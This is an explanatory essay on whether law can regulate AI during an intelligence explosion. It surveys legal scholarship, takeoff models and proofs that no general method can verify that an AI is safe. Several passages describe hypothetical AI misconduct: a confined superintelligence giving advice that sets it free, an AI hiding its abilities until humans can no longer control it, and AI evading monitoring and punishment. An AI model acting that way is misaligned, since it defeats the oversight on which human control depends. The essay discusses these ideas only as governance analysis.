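# Can Law Keep Pace with an Intelligence Explosion?

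## What it would mean for law to keep pace

An intelligence explosion is a possible period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that years of progress happen in months or less. The British statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, when he imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that, because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. For most of the time since then, the idea was discussed mainly by philosophers, science-fiction writers and a few computer scientists. Legislators now have to consider it because AI companies use their models to help build the next ones, while a new law usually takes months or years to write and longer to apply. People who disagree about whether law could keep pace are often thinking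 of different periods, or of different parts of a regulator's job.

### The terms

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, set out the current account of an intelligence explosion. AI systems that can do research enlarge the workforce of the company that owns them, and the larger workforce builds better systems, which enlarge it again. The group estimates that once AI systems match expert researchers at roughly today's running costs, a single leading company's computers could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. Several things could slow this loop: ideas that get harder to find, shortages of computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and work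 that can't be rushed, such as long training runs. It is unsettled whether the loop would overcome these limits, and *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) records that many AI researchers reject the idea altogether.

Recursive self-improvement is the mechanism inside the loop, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a process that can run through AI agents, human staff, automated tests and computing equipment together, so despite the word "self", no program has to rewrite its own code. Writers also disagree about how much of the work the AI must do for the term to apply. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it even where humans still do almost everything and where the gains soon fizzle out. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published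 in June 2026, reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, a stage the company had not reached and did not consider inevitable. A legislator who wanted to ban recursive self-improvement would have to choose between these definitions, because Ord's would outlaw what the leading AI companies do every day, while Anthropic's would, by the company's own account, have outlawed nothing it was doing at the time.

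Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* stresses that the AI must be superior in "virtually all domains", so a chess program that beats every human does not qualify. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Each major release changes which models are in this group, so the models covered by a law about frontier models keep changing.

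The singularity is the supposed point beyond which technological change is too fast or too strange for people to foresee or direct. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which popularised the term, described a point at which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The singularity differs from an intelligence explosion, though people often use the terms as synonyms. An intelligence explosion happens to AI research, and may lead to the singularity, which is a loss of human foresight and control. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) puts the terms in a causal chain, with recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, the intelligence explosion as the process and the singularity as the hypothesised end state.

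An intelligence explosion and a singularity could each occur without the other. If AI research made five years' progress in five months and then hit a hard limit, that would be an intelligence explosion, but people might still understand the resulting world. Vinge thought that computer networks, brain-computer interfaces or biology might bring about the singularity without self-improving AI.

Mathematics makes the same distinction more precise. Suppose the capability of AI systems, $A$, grows at a rate that depends on its present level, $dA/dt = kA^r$. If $r = 1$, growth is exponential. If $r$ is above 1, capability approaches infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord shows that growth can be explosive without a singularity: under $dA/dt = A \log A$, capability eventually overtakes every exponential curve but remains finite at every date. He also doubts that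 anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. The equations are meant to describe one stretch of growth, after which some limit takes over. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) likewise treats a singularity in finite time as a stronger hypothesis than accelerating growth.

Outside mathematics, people now use the word "singularity" loosely. In 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, counted three schools of thought that used it to mean different things, only one of which was the intelligence explosion. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the world was now in the singularity. "Intelligence explosion" is the more useful term for questions about law because it describes a rate, which can be compared with the time a legislature or a court needs.

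### One rule, from bill to court

*Advanced AI Governance* defines governance to include norms, policies, processes and institutions as well as laws. Law differs from the rest in that a state can compel people to obey it. To do so, the state must make a rule, notice what happens, enforce the rule, and have power over those it binds.

Suppose a legislature considers a bill that requires a company to give a public testing office a copy of each frontier model it finishes training, then wait thirty days before using that model to develop the next one. The bill defines a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it.

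The legislature first has to make the rule. Suppose a member introduces the bill in January. Committees hear from companies and academics, the drafters argue over the computation figure, and the legislature votes in the autumn. The testing office then needs a budget, engineers and a secure procedure for receiving models. The rule takes effect eighteen months after the bill was introduced. At an ordinary pace of progress, this delay is tolerable. Companies have trained some new models in the meantime, and the computation figure may need an amendment. With an acceleration factor of ten, each calendar month brings ten months of progress at the earlier pace, so those eighteen months bring fifteen years of progress and the technology the rule was written for is obsolete by the time it takes effect.

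The people who make and apply the law do not speed up along with the machines. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) compare a tenfold acceleration to a world where technology advances as usual but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They also point out that many institutions run on rigid schedules. A legislature can shorten its schedule in an emergency, but usually by cutting the hearings where it would learn about what it is regulating.

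Once the invented rule is in force, somebody has to notice whether companies follow it. That is difficult because the rule concerns internal deployment, a company's use of a model for its own work, which customers and journalists don't see. Chan and colleagues observe that much of the data a government would need exists only inside the companies, and that existing reporting laws either cover internal research poorly or leave open which indicators a company must report. Voluntary disclosure has limits too. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that when METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic had made two years' progress in one, judged by its earlier pace, Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors. A testing office that depends on what companies choose to send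 it would face the same problem, with less goodwill from the companies.

Suppose the office learns of a breach anyway, because an engineer reports that her employer put a new model to work on research nine days after training ended. The office fines the company, which argues in court that it only improved a model the office tested last year, rather than training a new one. The argument has some basis, since Chan and colleagues mention repeated improvement of the same model as a possible way around slow training runs, and the drafters of the bill had not thought of it. The trial takes a year and the appeal another. Enforcement need not be slow at every stage, because a judge can order the company to stop in the meantime, and courts sometimes issue such orders within days, but the judge has to understand the dispute first.

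Faster progress also changes the company's incentives. At the ordinary pace, a thirty-day wait loses the company at most a month's progress. With an acceleration factor of ten, the same wait could put it as much as ten months' progress, measured at the old pace, behind any rival that does not wait. Companies may then choose to break the rule and pay a fine that once deterred all of them.

The remaining task is enforcement, which lawyers can usually take for granted. A company ordinarily has to obey a judgment because the state can empty its bank accounts, shut its data centres and prosecute its directors. The state has less power over developers abroad, and Vinge thought the military and economic advantage of advanced AI so great that a law forbidding it would merely ensure that someone else got it first. Enforcement might also weaken at home. If an AI system acted outside its operator's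 control, an order to the operator would change little. And if one company gained a large enough lead, it could become more powerful than the state. Chan and colleagues write that existing checks on power function "only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others".

A government can succeed at one of these tasks and still fail at another. A legislature could pass the thirty-day rule years before it is needed, which is roughly what Chan and colleagues recommend for AI policy in general. Because progress during an explosion would outpace normal policymaking, they want governments to prepare measures beforehand and activate them as evidence comes in. But passing the rule early would not provide the testing office with inspectors. A government could also place excellent inspectors inside every AI company and have them watch, in real time, conduct that no statute forbids. Even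 with both the statute and the inspectors, it could be delayed for two years in the courts, or win within a week and discover that the data centre is now in another country. The question of whether law keeps pace is therefore clear only if it specifies the task.

### Before or after harm, fixed or open

The thirty-day wait is ex ante regulation, which applies before any harm occurs, while ex post regulation applies afterwards. If a company's model corrupted a hospital's records and the hospital sued for damages, the court would be regulating the company ex post, and other companies would take more care for fear of similar suits.

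An approaching intelligence explosion strains both ex ante and ex post regulation. Ex ante regulation requires legislators to foresee what will need restraining. Scholars of technology have long doubted that they can, citing the pacing problem (technology tends to change faster than the law that governs it) and the Collingridge dilemma (a technology is easy to change before its effects are known and hard to change afterward). Ex post regulation avoids the need for foresight because what went wrong is already known. But it depends on a victim who can sue, a defendant who can pay, and enough time to learn from one harm before the next. It also depends on a working court, which may not exist after a harm as large as the collapse of a government.

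Lawyers also distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as "wait thirty days", fixes in advance what people may do. A standard leaves the judgment to be made later, usually by a court. The bill could have told companies to take "reasonable care" before using a new model in research, and a judge would then have decided whether nine days of testing met that standard. Compliance with the thirty-day rule is easy to check, but the number is a guess made when the bill was drafted, and it becomes outdated. "Reasonable care" can mean one thing for the models of 2026 and another for those of 2028 without an amendment. However, companies learn what the standard required of them only when a court tells them, perhaps several model generations too late.

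The choice between rules and standards is separate from the choice between regulating ex ante and ex post. A licensing office can apply a standard, such as "adequately safe", before a model goes into use, and a statute can set a rule that applies after harm occurs, such as a fixed sum in damages for each person harmed.

Real drafting tends to blur the line between rules and standards. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a 2026 bill from Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. This is a much lower bar than Bostrom's definition, which requires a system to greatly exceed humans in virtually all domains. The bill's definition looks like a rule, but in practice it would work much like a standard, because an agency or a judge would have to decide how broad a "broad range" is.

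### Three positions

One view is that law stays effective, although delay makes it clumsy. AI development depends on companies, staff, chips and power supplies that states can regulate. Legislatures can also enact broad duties early and leave agencies and courts to apply them to new developments.

Another view is that law fails as an intelligence explosion nears, because events would move too fast for people to deliberate about or supervise, and competition would give companies and governments strong reasons to evade any remaining restraints. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) found a number of commentators already making the argument about speed.

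The most sweeping view is that law becomes irrelevant after an intelligence explosion. Legal commands work because the state is stronger than those it commands, and superintelligent systems, or the few people who control them, might be stronger than any state. Vinge expected "a throwing away of all the previous rules", which would presumably include statutes, though he had more than statutes in mind.

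These views concern different periods, so a person can hold more than one of them. One could think that present laws restrain AI companies reasonably well, that the same laws would fail in the last months before an explosion, and that no law would matter much afterwards. Someone else might expect law to fail during the rapid change and recover later, with law-abiding AI systems enforcing it. The view that law stays effective and the view that it fails conflict only about the approach to an explosion and the explosion itself. When that approach begins is a matter of judgment. Chan and colleagues think that the productivity gains from automated research have not yet reached the level an explosion would require, but that the newest systems are probably getting close.

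## 1965 to 2021: why early writers expected law to fall behind

Writers expected law to fall behind AI long before there was much AI to regulate. Two groups reached this view, mostly without reading each other. Mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers writing about the singularity asked whether any government could prevent or steer it. Scholars of law and technology asked why statutes so often arrive late, usually with cars, chemicals or the internet in mind. In *Accelerating AI* (2010), the law professor John McGinnis took up both questions and observed that legal scholars had paid AI little attention. Some years later, the lawyer Brian Haney complained that legal scholars still denied or ignored how fast AI was advancing, and that they urged regulators to concentrate on more immediate harms.

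These writers gave three kinds of reasons. A law may arrive too late, it may hold back the people who obey it while their rivals carry on, or the government may be unable to see whether anyone is breaking it. These problems are separate, so a country that could pass good statutes in a week would still have to worry about foreign rivals and hidden laboratories within its borders.

### One machine or a race

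*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) described how an intelligence explosion might begin, three years before the paper that made the idea famous. Engineers would start with a machine with only the potential of a small lizard, then pay far more for one with the potential of a human baby. For slightly more money, they could have a baby Newton. They would educate it, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. Science would then advance far faster than ever before, with medicine making "giant strides every month". Good guessed that this would happen in 1978.

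Good did think about government. He expected the machines to cause unemployment and, by eliminating disease, overpopulation, and he thought they would have to give political and economic advice to make up for the trouble they caused. He also saw a danger in rival machines, so he wanted there eventually to be only one, controlled by the United Nations. If America and Russia built the first two, he supposed the machines would end the competition themselves by meeting at a summit and deciding to join together.

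In the 1965 paper, Good wrote that human survival depends on the "early construction" of an ultraintelligent machine (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). Anyone who accepts this will see a law that delays the machine as dangerous. Good also called the machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He argued that a machine that can design machines will soon leave human intelligence far behind, so people will depend on its cooperation. Good did not foresee that several companies, in more than one country, would be building such systems at once.

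By 1993 Vinge had dropped the assumptions that the machine would be docile and that there would be only one. He concluded that a ban merely changes who builds superhuman AI first, because competition will always lead someone to pursue the advantages of automation, even if every government understands the threat and is "in deadly fear of it". The argument would be just as strong if the technology took a century to arrive.

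He applied the same reasoning to rules built into the machine. Rules strict enough to make it safe would also make it less capable, and people competing with one another would prefer the more capable and more dangerous version. He thought confinement would fail too, because a mind that thought a million times faster than the people confining it would have years of its own time to devise helpful advice that would also set it free.

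Vinge also expected the decisive event to come as a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers who caused it, and he wondered what the world would look like a month or two later, or a day or two later. A legislature that waited for that event as evidence that it needed to act would have almost no time to respond.

Vinge's argument about competition shows only that one country's ban fails if others carry on. It doesn't show that a ban by all of them would fail, since governments that fear the same thing have a reason to hold each other to an agreement. To conclude that, Vinge also had to assume that a government or company could break the agreement without being caught, or would not care if it were. He was not a complete fatalist, however. He compared the singularity to an avalanche and thought people could still set the initial conditions, though he was unsure what the right nudge would be.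 He said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

### Research in a garage

McGinnis supplied the premise about secrecy. He was answering Bill Joy, formerly the chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, who had called for people to give up the technologies that lead to human-level AI. McGinnis's argument has four steps:

1. Military power depends on computing, so no state will give up AI on its own. If the United States did, hostile states would have more reason to develop it.
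2. The alternative is a treaty, which needs inspectors. International institutions already struggle to verify limits on nuclear weapons, even though a bomb requires relatively few technologies and a large infrastructure.
3. AI is much harder to inspect. Many routes may lead to it, and people can do the research "in a garage", or in institutions no richer than a college.
4. A worldwide ban is therefore unworkable, and even a ban on a country's own residents would be hard to enforce, because the results of the research are so lucrative.

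Joy had suggested that scientists take an oath, like the one doctors take, not to work on AI that could displace humanity. McGinnis thought that many would refuse because they did not share Joy's fears, and that governments and private rewards would tempt or compel others to break it. Even a scientist who wanted to keep the oath would struggle to, because nobody can predict which discoveries will advance AI.

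He preferred government funding for "friendly AI", AI that would not become a danger to people of its own accord. He did not think officials knew enough to write requirements for such a system, or could define the goal well enough to offer a prize. So he proposed grants on the model of the National Institutes of Health, the American medical research agency, with panels of computer and cognitive scientists choosing projects that had suitable safeguards. The programme would start small. If friendly AI kept a lead in computing power, it could help people guard against other kinds. He later proposed, in Law & Liberty's *Accelerate Rather than Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, giving green cards to foreigners with doctorates after security checks.

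McGinnis also believed that technology was outrunning government, and he saw AI as part of the solution. He expected it to help governments analyze data better, so they would learn sooner which inventions were dangerous and which fears were unfounded. This gave him another reason to oppose slowing AI down.

The premise that has changed most is that a small team could build advanced AI in a garage. Such a team can still have a good idea about algorithms, but training a frontier model now takes data centres full of specialised chips, and a data centre is hard to hide. McGinnis allowed for this kind of change when he said that prohibitions would fail "at least under current technology and current geopolitics". *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends exploring controls embedded in AI chips as a way to verify international limits on AI. Such controls would have been of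 little use when a college laboratory could do leading work. They still need research, however, and inspectors who can count chips may still be unable to tell what the chips are being used for. The premise about military rivalry has not weakened in the same way.

McGinnis's argument also has a gap that does not depend on changes in technology. He treated prohibition and heavy regulation together but showed mainly that prohibition would fail. A duty to report large experiments, or to test a system before selling it, requires less work from inspectors than a ban and costs companies less to obey. Such duties could be worthwhile even if some people evaded them.

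### Review boards, and machines that cannot be punished

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and his co-author Joshua Fox wanted research institutions to restrain work on artificial general intelligence (AI with the broad abilities of a person), which they considered unethical without careful safety design beforehand. According to LessWrong's *Regulation and AI Risk*, they proposed review boards for projects that might lead to general AI, similar to those universities already have for medical and social research.

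Future of Privacy Forum's *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (2019) took as its main model the committees that oversee laboratory biosafety, and added features from those that protect human subjects and animals. Some companies set up their own boards, with mixed results. Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* reports that a committee at DeepMind played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, the company's system for predicting protein structures, but counts Google's external advisory council among the failures. A company's board usually has only the power the company gives it, whereas a university board has power largely because governments and funders insist on its approval.

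Competition between projects is also a problem for review boards. LessWrong's article cites Kaushal and Nolan, who argued in 2015 that rules on developing general AI would let any project that skirted them move faster. Like McGinnis, they preferred public funding, but for projects that met set criteria and possibly on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), Yampolskiy and Fox made a more basic argument about law. People obey the law partly because they fear punishment and partly because they gain from cooperating with others. Neither motive would make an AI far more powerful than humanity obey, because it could evade monitoring and resist punishment, and it would need nothing that people could offer. Yampolskiy and Fox were answering the economist Robin Hanson, who thought that law could keep the peace even with vastly superhuman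 machines. They agreed with him that law and trade "may be enough" in the earlier period, when AI systems are near human ability and perhaps resemble people in their motives. Their argument applies only after AI has become much stronger than the state.

They thought that expert review would reduce risk while AI remained less intelligent than humans, but would guarantee nothing afterwards. One of their reasons for hope now looks out of date. They wrote that a designed AI could be more transparent than a person because it could show others its source code. That was reasonable to expect of software whose goals a programmer had written down. The behaviour of today's models comes mostly from billions of numbers adjusted in training, so reading the program that runs them reveals little about what they will do.

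### How much time a takeoff leaves

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made speed central. Bostrom called the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence the takeoff, and he described its pace with a simple equation:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here $I$ is the system's intelligence, $O$ is "optimisation power", the amount of skilled design effort applied to improving the system, and $R is "recalcitrance", how strongly the system resists improvement. At first, human engineers provide most of the effort. Bostrom called the point where the AI begins to provide most of it the crossover. If the AI's contribution then rises in proportion to its intelligence while recalcitrance stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also falls, growth is faster still.

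The online reading group *Superintelligence 6* summarises the three takeoff speeds Bostrom distinguished. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, so legislatures have time to hold hearings, try out laws and amend them, and states can negotiate treaties. A moderate takeoff lasts months or years, so governments can respond but have little time to test a policy or settle disputes with one another. A fast takeoff is over within minutes, hours or days, which leaves no time to deliberate, so only laws already in force can matter. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff less likely than the other two.

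His warning to lawmakers depends on this judgment of likelihood, on which experts disagreed. *The Intelligence Explosion*, an essay on the book, cites a survey in which experts' combined estimates gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving within two years of human-level AI and a 75% chance within thirty. Writers also label takeoff speeds differently. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a takeoff lasting some months fast, while Bostrom would call it moderate. Their usage may suit a legislature better, because most statutes take longer than that to pass.

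Bostrom's case for speed relied partly on unused resources. A machine that reached human level and could read very quickly might learn a great deal from the internet at once. A participant in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion objected that developers would already have used such an easy source of improvement on the way to human level. Companies did roughly that, training their language models on vast amounts of internet text years before the models could do a researcher's job. The same participant thought Bostrom had given too little reason to expect one project's design effort to rival the rest of the world's. Using up the internet removes one route to a sudden jump, but automated researchers might still speed up the search for new ideas.

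A slow takeoff might help law less than it seems to. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that a single project with an obvious and well-argued danger would be stopped, whereas researchers making many small advances might not evaluate the risks carefully at each step. Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, whose 2012 work LessWrong's article also describes, feared that politicians might not act until an achievement as startling as Sputnik made general AI seem real, and that finishing the technology might then take less time than negotiating a treaty.

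### What lawyers meant by lag

Scholars of technology policy had been studying a similar problem that did not involve superintelligence. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma in which people at first know too little about a technology's harms to justify controlling it, and by the time they know enough, control is slow and expensive. In *From Ethics to Law* (2023), the Singapore legal scholar Simon Chesterman illustrates this with a British Royal Commission that studied motor cars in 1906 and identified dust from the roads as the main danger. Transport now produces about a quarter of the world's energy-related carbon dioxide emissions, and governments find those emissions very hard to reduce.

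Neither of Collingridge's premises is about speed, and his dilemma held for cars, which took decades to spread. Because he doubted that people could predict a technology's harms, he advised them to keep decisions flexible and reversible so they could correct mistakes as they learned. This remedy does need time, because people must observe the result of one decision before making the next. In an intelligence explosion, a company might build several new generations of AI while a regulator was still studying the first.

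Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, popularised the term "pacing problem" in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, a 2011 volume he edited with colleagues. He argued that the gap would widen because technology was advancing at an accelerating rate while the institutions that make law were, if anything, slowing down. In the United States, Congress was often deadlocked, agencies had to complete more and more procedure before issuing a rule, and courts had long backlogs. Marchant suggested laws that expire unless renewed, scheduled reviews, and "soft law" such as industry codes, which organisations can change without a vote in a legislature.

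The gap between law and technology grows only if the technology's doubling time shortens or the legislature slows down. Suppose a law takes eighteen months to write and apply, and the capability it concerns doubles every two years. By the time the law takes effect, the technology will be about 1.7 times as capable as when drafting began. The factor will be the same for each later law. If progress became ten times as fast, the technology would become about 180 times as capable in those eighteen months. Marchant's first premise was a modest version of what an intelligence explosion would bring, and his second premise would hardly be needed.

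The Australian scholar Lyria Bennett Moses thought that complaints about lag treated several problems as one, and in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) she distinguished four. A new technology may allow conduct that calls for a new rule. People may be unsure how an existing rule applies to the technology. An existing rule may cover too much or too little when applied to it. Or a rule may lose its purpose because the facts behind it have changed. All four could arise with AI. Perhaps no law yet sets how long a company must wait before it uses a new model for research. Judges may disagree about whether an improved version of an old model counts as new. A compute threshold may cover a harmless model and miss a dangerous one, and it may become pointless if developers learn to achieve the same ability with much less computation.

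These problems need different remedies. A court can resolve an uncertainty without waiting for the legislature, and an agency with the right powers can change a threshold. Much old law needs no change. Fraud committed with a new AI system, for example, is still fraud. Chesterman made a similar point about the many statements of AI ethics published after 2016. Their demands for accountability, privacy and non-discrimination mostly amounted to asking people to obey laws that most countries already had. Bennett Moses gives a strong reply to anyone who believes that each new AI model makes existing law useless. Her reply is less helpful for an intelligence explosion, where the missing rule would concern the pace of AI research itself, which older laws had little reason to address.

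### What a regulator can see

The American lawyer Matthew Scherer was more concerned with secrecy than with speed. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), he compared AI with earlier sources of public danger, which governments could find by looking for factories, and named four features that made AI harder to regulate. Its development could be discreet, because it needed little visible infrastructure. It could be diffuse, with contributors to one project in many places. It could be discrete, meaning that people might make the components separately and nobody would see what the components could do until someone combined them. And it was opaque, because outsiders often could not work out how a finished system operated. A regulator would therefore struggle to find dangerous work before it caused harm. Suing afterwards would also be difficult, partly because courts usually hold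 people liable only for harm they could have foreseen.

Scherer still saw some hope for regulation. According to LessWrong's article, he thought the growing role of governments and large corporations in AI research made the field easier to regulate. He proposed an agency that would certify AI systems as safe. The makers of certified systems would face limited liability, while the makers of uncertified ones would be liable for harm even if they had been careful. This would give developers a reason to come forward, so the agency would not have to find them all.

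Large companies dominate the development of frontier models much more than they did in 2016. Development is no longer especially discreet or diffuse, since a handful of companies do the most expensive training. The components are still partly separate, because other people can attach tools to a model or combine it with other software after its release. Opacity has become worse. In *We, the Robots?* (2021), Chesterman distinguishes three forms of it. Some programs are too complicated for anyone but a specialist to follow, and a court can call an expert. Some are trade secrets, and a court can order the company to reveal them. But some machine-learning systems are difficult or impossible to explain in human terms, and neither an expert nor a court order can do much to make them understandable.

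### When to act

That book is mainly about the "narrow" AI of its time, which performed specific tasks. When Chesterman wrote about speed, he usually meant how fast machines operate. For example, computers trade shares so quickly that stock exchanges use "circuit-breakers" to halt the market. Rapid trading is a different problem from rapid AI progress, but a pause is one possible response to both.

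Chesterman considered two responses to Collingridge's dilemma. One is the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty about a serious harm is no excuse for failing to guard against it. He thought people often misapplied it to AI. The harm a driverless car can do is well understood, and a regulator can weigh it against the harm done by human drivers. Among the cases he discussed, only the prospect of general AI turning on its makers involved real uncertainty about both the nature and the probability of the danger. The other response is what nineteenth-century British officials called "masterly inactivity", or watchful restraint. Chesterman thought it could buy time to develop a strategy but was not a strategy itself. While governments wait, judges still make law, but only after something has gone wrong.

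In 2023, Chesterman judged that stopping research well short of general AI would be "an excessive response if implemented today", because general AI still seemed far off. He wanted measures such as kill switches to become mandatory if a path to it became clearer. General AI now seems closer. Writing in 2026, Chan and colleagues thought the newest systems were probably approaching the research gains that an intelligence explosion would require. By Chesterman's test, the time to make such measures mandatory is now much nearer and may already have come.

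Chesterman's other objection to a ban concerned competition. When the United States restricted stem cell research in 2001, he wrote, its scientists fell behind those abroad. He argued that a ban on general AI in one country would be ineffective without a treaty and a competent body to administer it. But China and the United States, the countries best able to establish worldwide rules, had the least interest in doing so, because both were wary of international limits on their economic development and political independence. This is close to Vinge's argument, but Chesterman's conclusion was milder because he described the two countries' interests as they stood, and those could change.

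### A crime of omission

*Arrival of Singularity and Role of Criminal Law* (Magata, 2021) brought the two literatures together. Osamu Magata, a law professor at Chuo University in Tokyo, took his account of the danger largely from Bostrom, in which a general AI might hide its abilities until it became a superintelligence that people could no longer control, and might then destroy or enslave them. Magata placed the singularity at the moment that superintelligence emerged. He argued that voluntary guidelines would not prevent this because researchers would continue their work to keep up with one another.

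Existing criminal law would not prevent it either. Most offences require that a harmful result has occurred, and after this result there might be no one left to prosecute. The law of attempts requires a specific risk to something the law protects. Offences of preparation require an intention to bring about the result, which most AI researchers do not have. Many would not even meet the lower standard of *dolus eventualis*, which covers someone who foresees a harm and accepts that it may happen.

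Magata therefore suggested new offences that would apply before AI reached human level, while people could still control it. Researchers would commit a crime if they failed to build in an appropriate safety system or an appropriate program to prevent hostility to humans. The law would protect a new interest, which he called the "autonomous existence of humankind". This addresses the problem of speed because the duty would exist before anyone needed it.

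Magata's proposal faces a difficulty like the one Collingridge described. A criminal law must be proportionate, and Magata thought the hardest part of that test was whether punishment is a suitable means to its end. A legislature must show with considerable certainty that the conduct it punishes is harmful. That evidence is scarce before human-level AI exists, and by the time there is plenty of it, the law may be too late. Magata asked whether harm on such a scale could justify an exception to proportionality, but left the question open. He also admitted that nobody agreed on what an "appropriate" safety system was. This is a serious problem for a criminal offence, because people need to know what they must do to stay out of prison. The problem remains as long as developers cannot reliably ensure or verify the absence of hostility that his proposal would require.

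Magata expected some researchers to go underground to avoid the law, and suggested punishing those who failed to report certain work on general AI. A duty to report would be easier to enforce now against a company that needs a large data centre than against the garage researcher McGinnis imagined, but it would still not reach people in countries without the law. Magata accepted that the rules would have to apply worldwide, and he hoped that stronger warnings from academics would persuade governments to adopt them.

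## 2016 to 2026: regulating systems whose behaviour is hard to predict

The criminal offence Magata proposed could work only if someone could check that an AI system would not turn hostile, and milder laws depend on similar predictions. A licensing office has to judge how a system will behave before people use it, and a court often has to decide whether a company should have foreseen a harm. If nobody can predict what AI systems will do, both tasks may be hopeless.

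People who call AI unpredictable may mean one of three things. The first is that no general method can predict the behaviour of every program. This is a theorem, and it matters the least of the three to lawmakers, though it sounds the most final. The second is that developers cannot currently predict what a particular model will do, which is an engineering limitation that could change. The third is that nobody can foresee the actions of a system more intelligent than any person.

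### No method for every program

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine correctly, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Computer scientists call this the halting problem. In the early 1950s, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Under Rice's theorem, no procedure can determine correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property. Harmlessness is one of these properties, provided someone can define it precisely.

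*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) applied this reasoning to AI. Suppose a perfect harm-checker could examine any program and its input and report correctly whether running it would harm people. Take any program $T$, and write a second program that runs $T$ in isolation and then, if $T$ finishes, does something certain to hurt people. The second program is harmful exactly when $T$ stops, so the harm-checker could be used to find out whether any program stops. It would then solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can do, so there can be no perfect harm-checker. The paper then assumes that a superintelligence could run any program, and concludes that no one can compute whether it is safe to let it act.

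This argument rules out a single checker that is right about every program, but engineers can still write proofs about individual programs, as Alfonseca and colleagues note they do in train scheduling. They reply that the technique works only for very restricted programs, while a superintelligence would have to take in the state of the whole world to be of any use against epidemics or poverty. That may be true, but it is a judgment about engineering and does not follow from the theorem. Rice's theorem also applies to ordinary software, and aviation authorities still certify aircraft that depend on such software.

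A licensing office would not need a perfect checker. It could approve only systems that come with a proof of safety, even though it would then refuse some harmless systems that nobody had proved harmless. Rice's theorem permits a checker that errs only by refusing safe systems. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) suggest how developers might satisfy such an office. They accept that no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary model is aligned, meaning that it does what its makers intend, but they show that developers could assemble AI systems from operations already proved aligned. Developers train frontier models rather than assembling them this way, and nobody has a mathematical definition of alignment that would cover everything people use them for, so an office that required proof today would license none of them.

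In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) proves that no algorithm can determine, for every self-improving AI with a safety certificate, whether it will still be safe after the next change it makes to itself. He concedes that an inspector could verify one fixed system at one moment, though the computation might take impractically long. As with the harm-checker, the proof concerns a method for all cases, so a developer might still prove that a particular change was harmless. But a regulator should treat a certificate as covering only one version of a system. An office could re-examine a model that changed once a year, but during an intelligence explosion a model might change every week. The office would then have to choose between delaying each version and letting versions through unexamined.

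### What developers cannot yet predict

Developers often do not know what their own models will do, and this matters more for present law. Arbel, Tokson and Lin point out in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that a model learns to do things in training that its designers never programmed, and that some of its abilities surprise them. Their example is ChatGPT, which was trained on language but turned out to play chess well. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) adds that a model's outputs are partly random, so the same request can produce different actions, and that a system may acquire goals only loosely connected to what it was trained for.

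Nobody knows how likely a new AI model is to fail seriously, or all the ways it could fail. This makes it harder to regulate than ordinary chance, such as a roll of dice, where the odds are known and a casino can plan around them. Better tests and better methods of reading a model's internal workings could reduce this ignorance. Lawmakers who assume it is permanent could therefore write rules that become too strict, while those who assume the problem is nearly solved may license something dangerous.

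### Predicting a more intelligent system

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives a short proof that people cannot fully predict a superintelligence. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be just as intelligent. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person.

The proof rules out only complete and exact prediction. Yampolskiy accepts that people might predict some of a superintelligence's decisions, or do better than chance. His inference that anyone who can predict a decision could also make it is open to question. A person might predict a system's behaviour by watching a copy run in a simulation, without becoming more intelligent. Testing before release attempts this, and it works as long as the copy behaves in the simulation as the original would outside.

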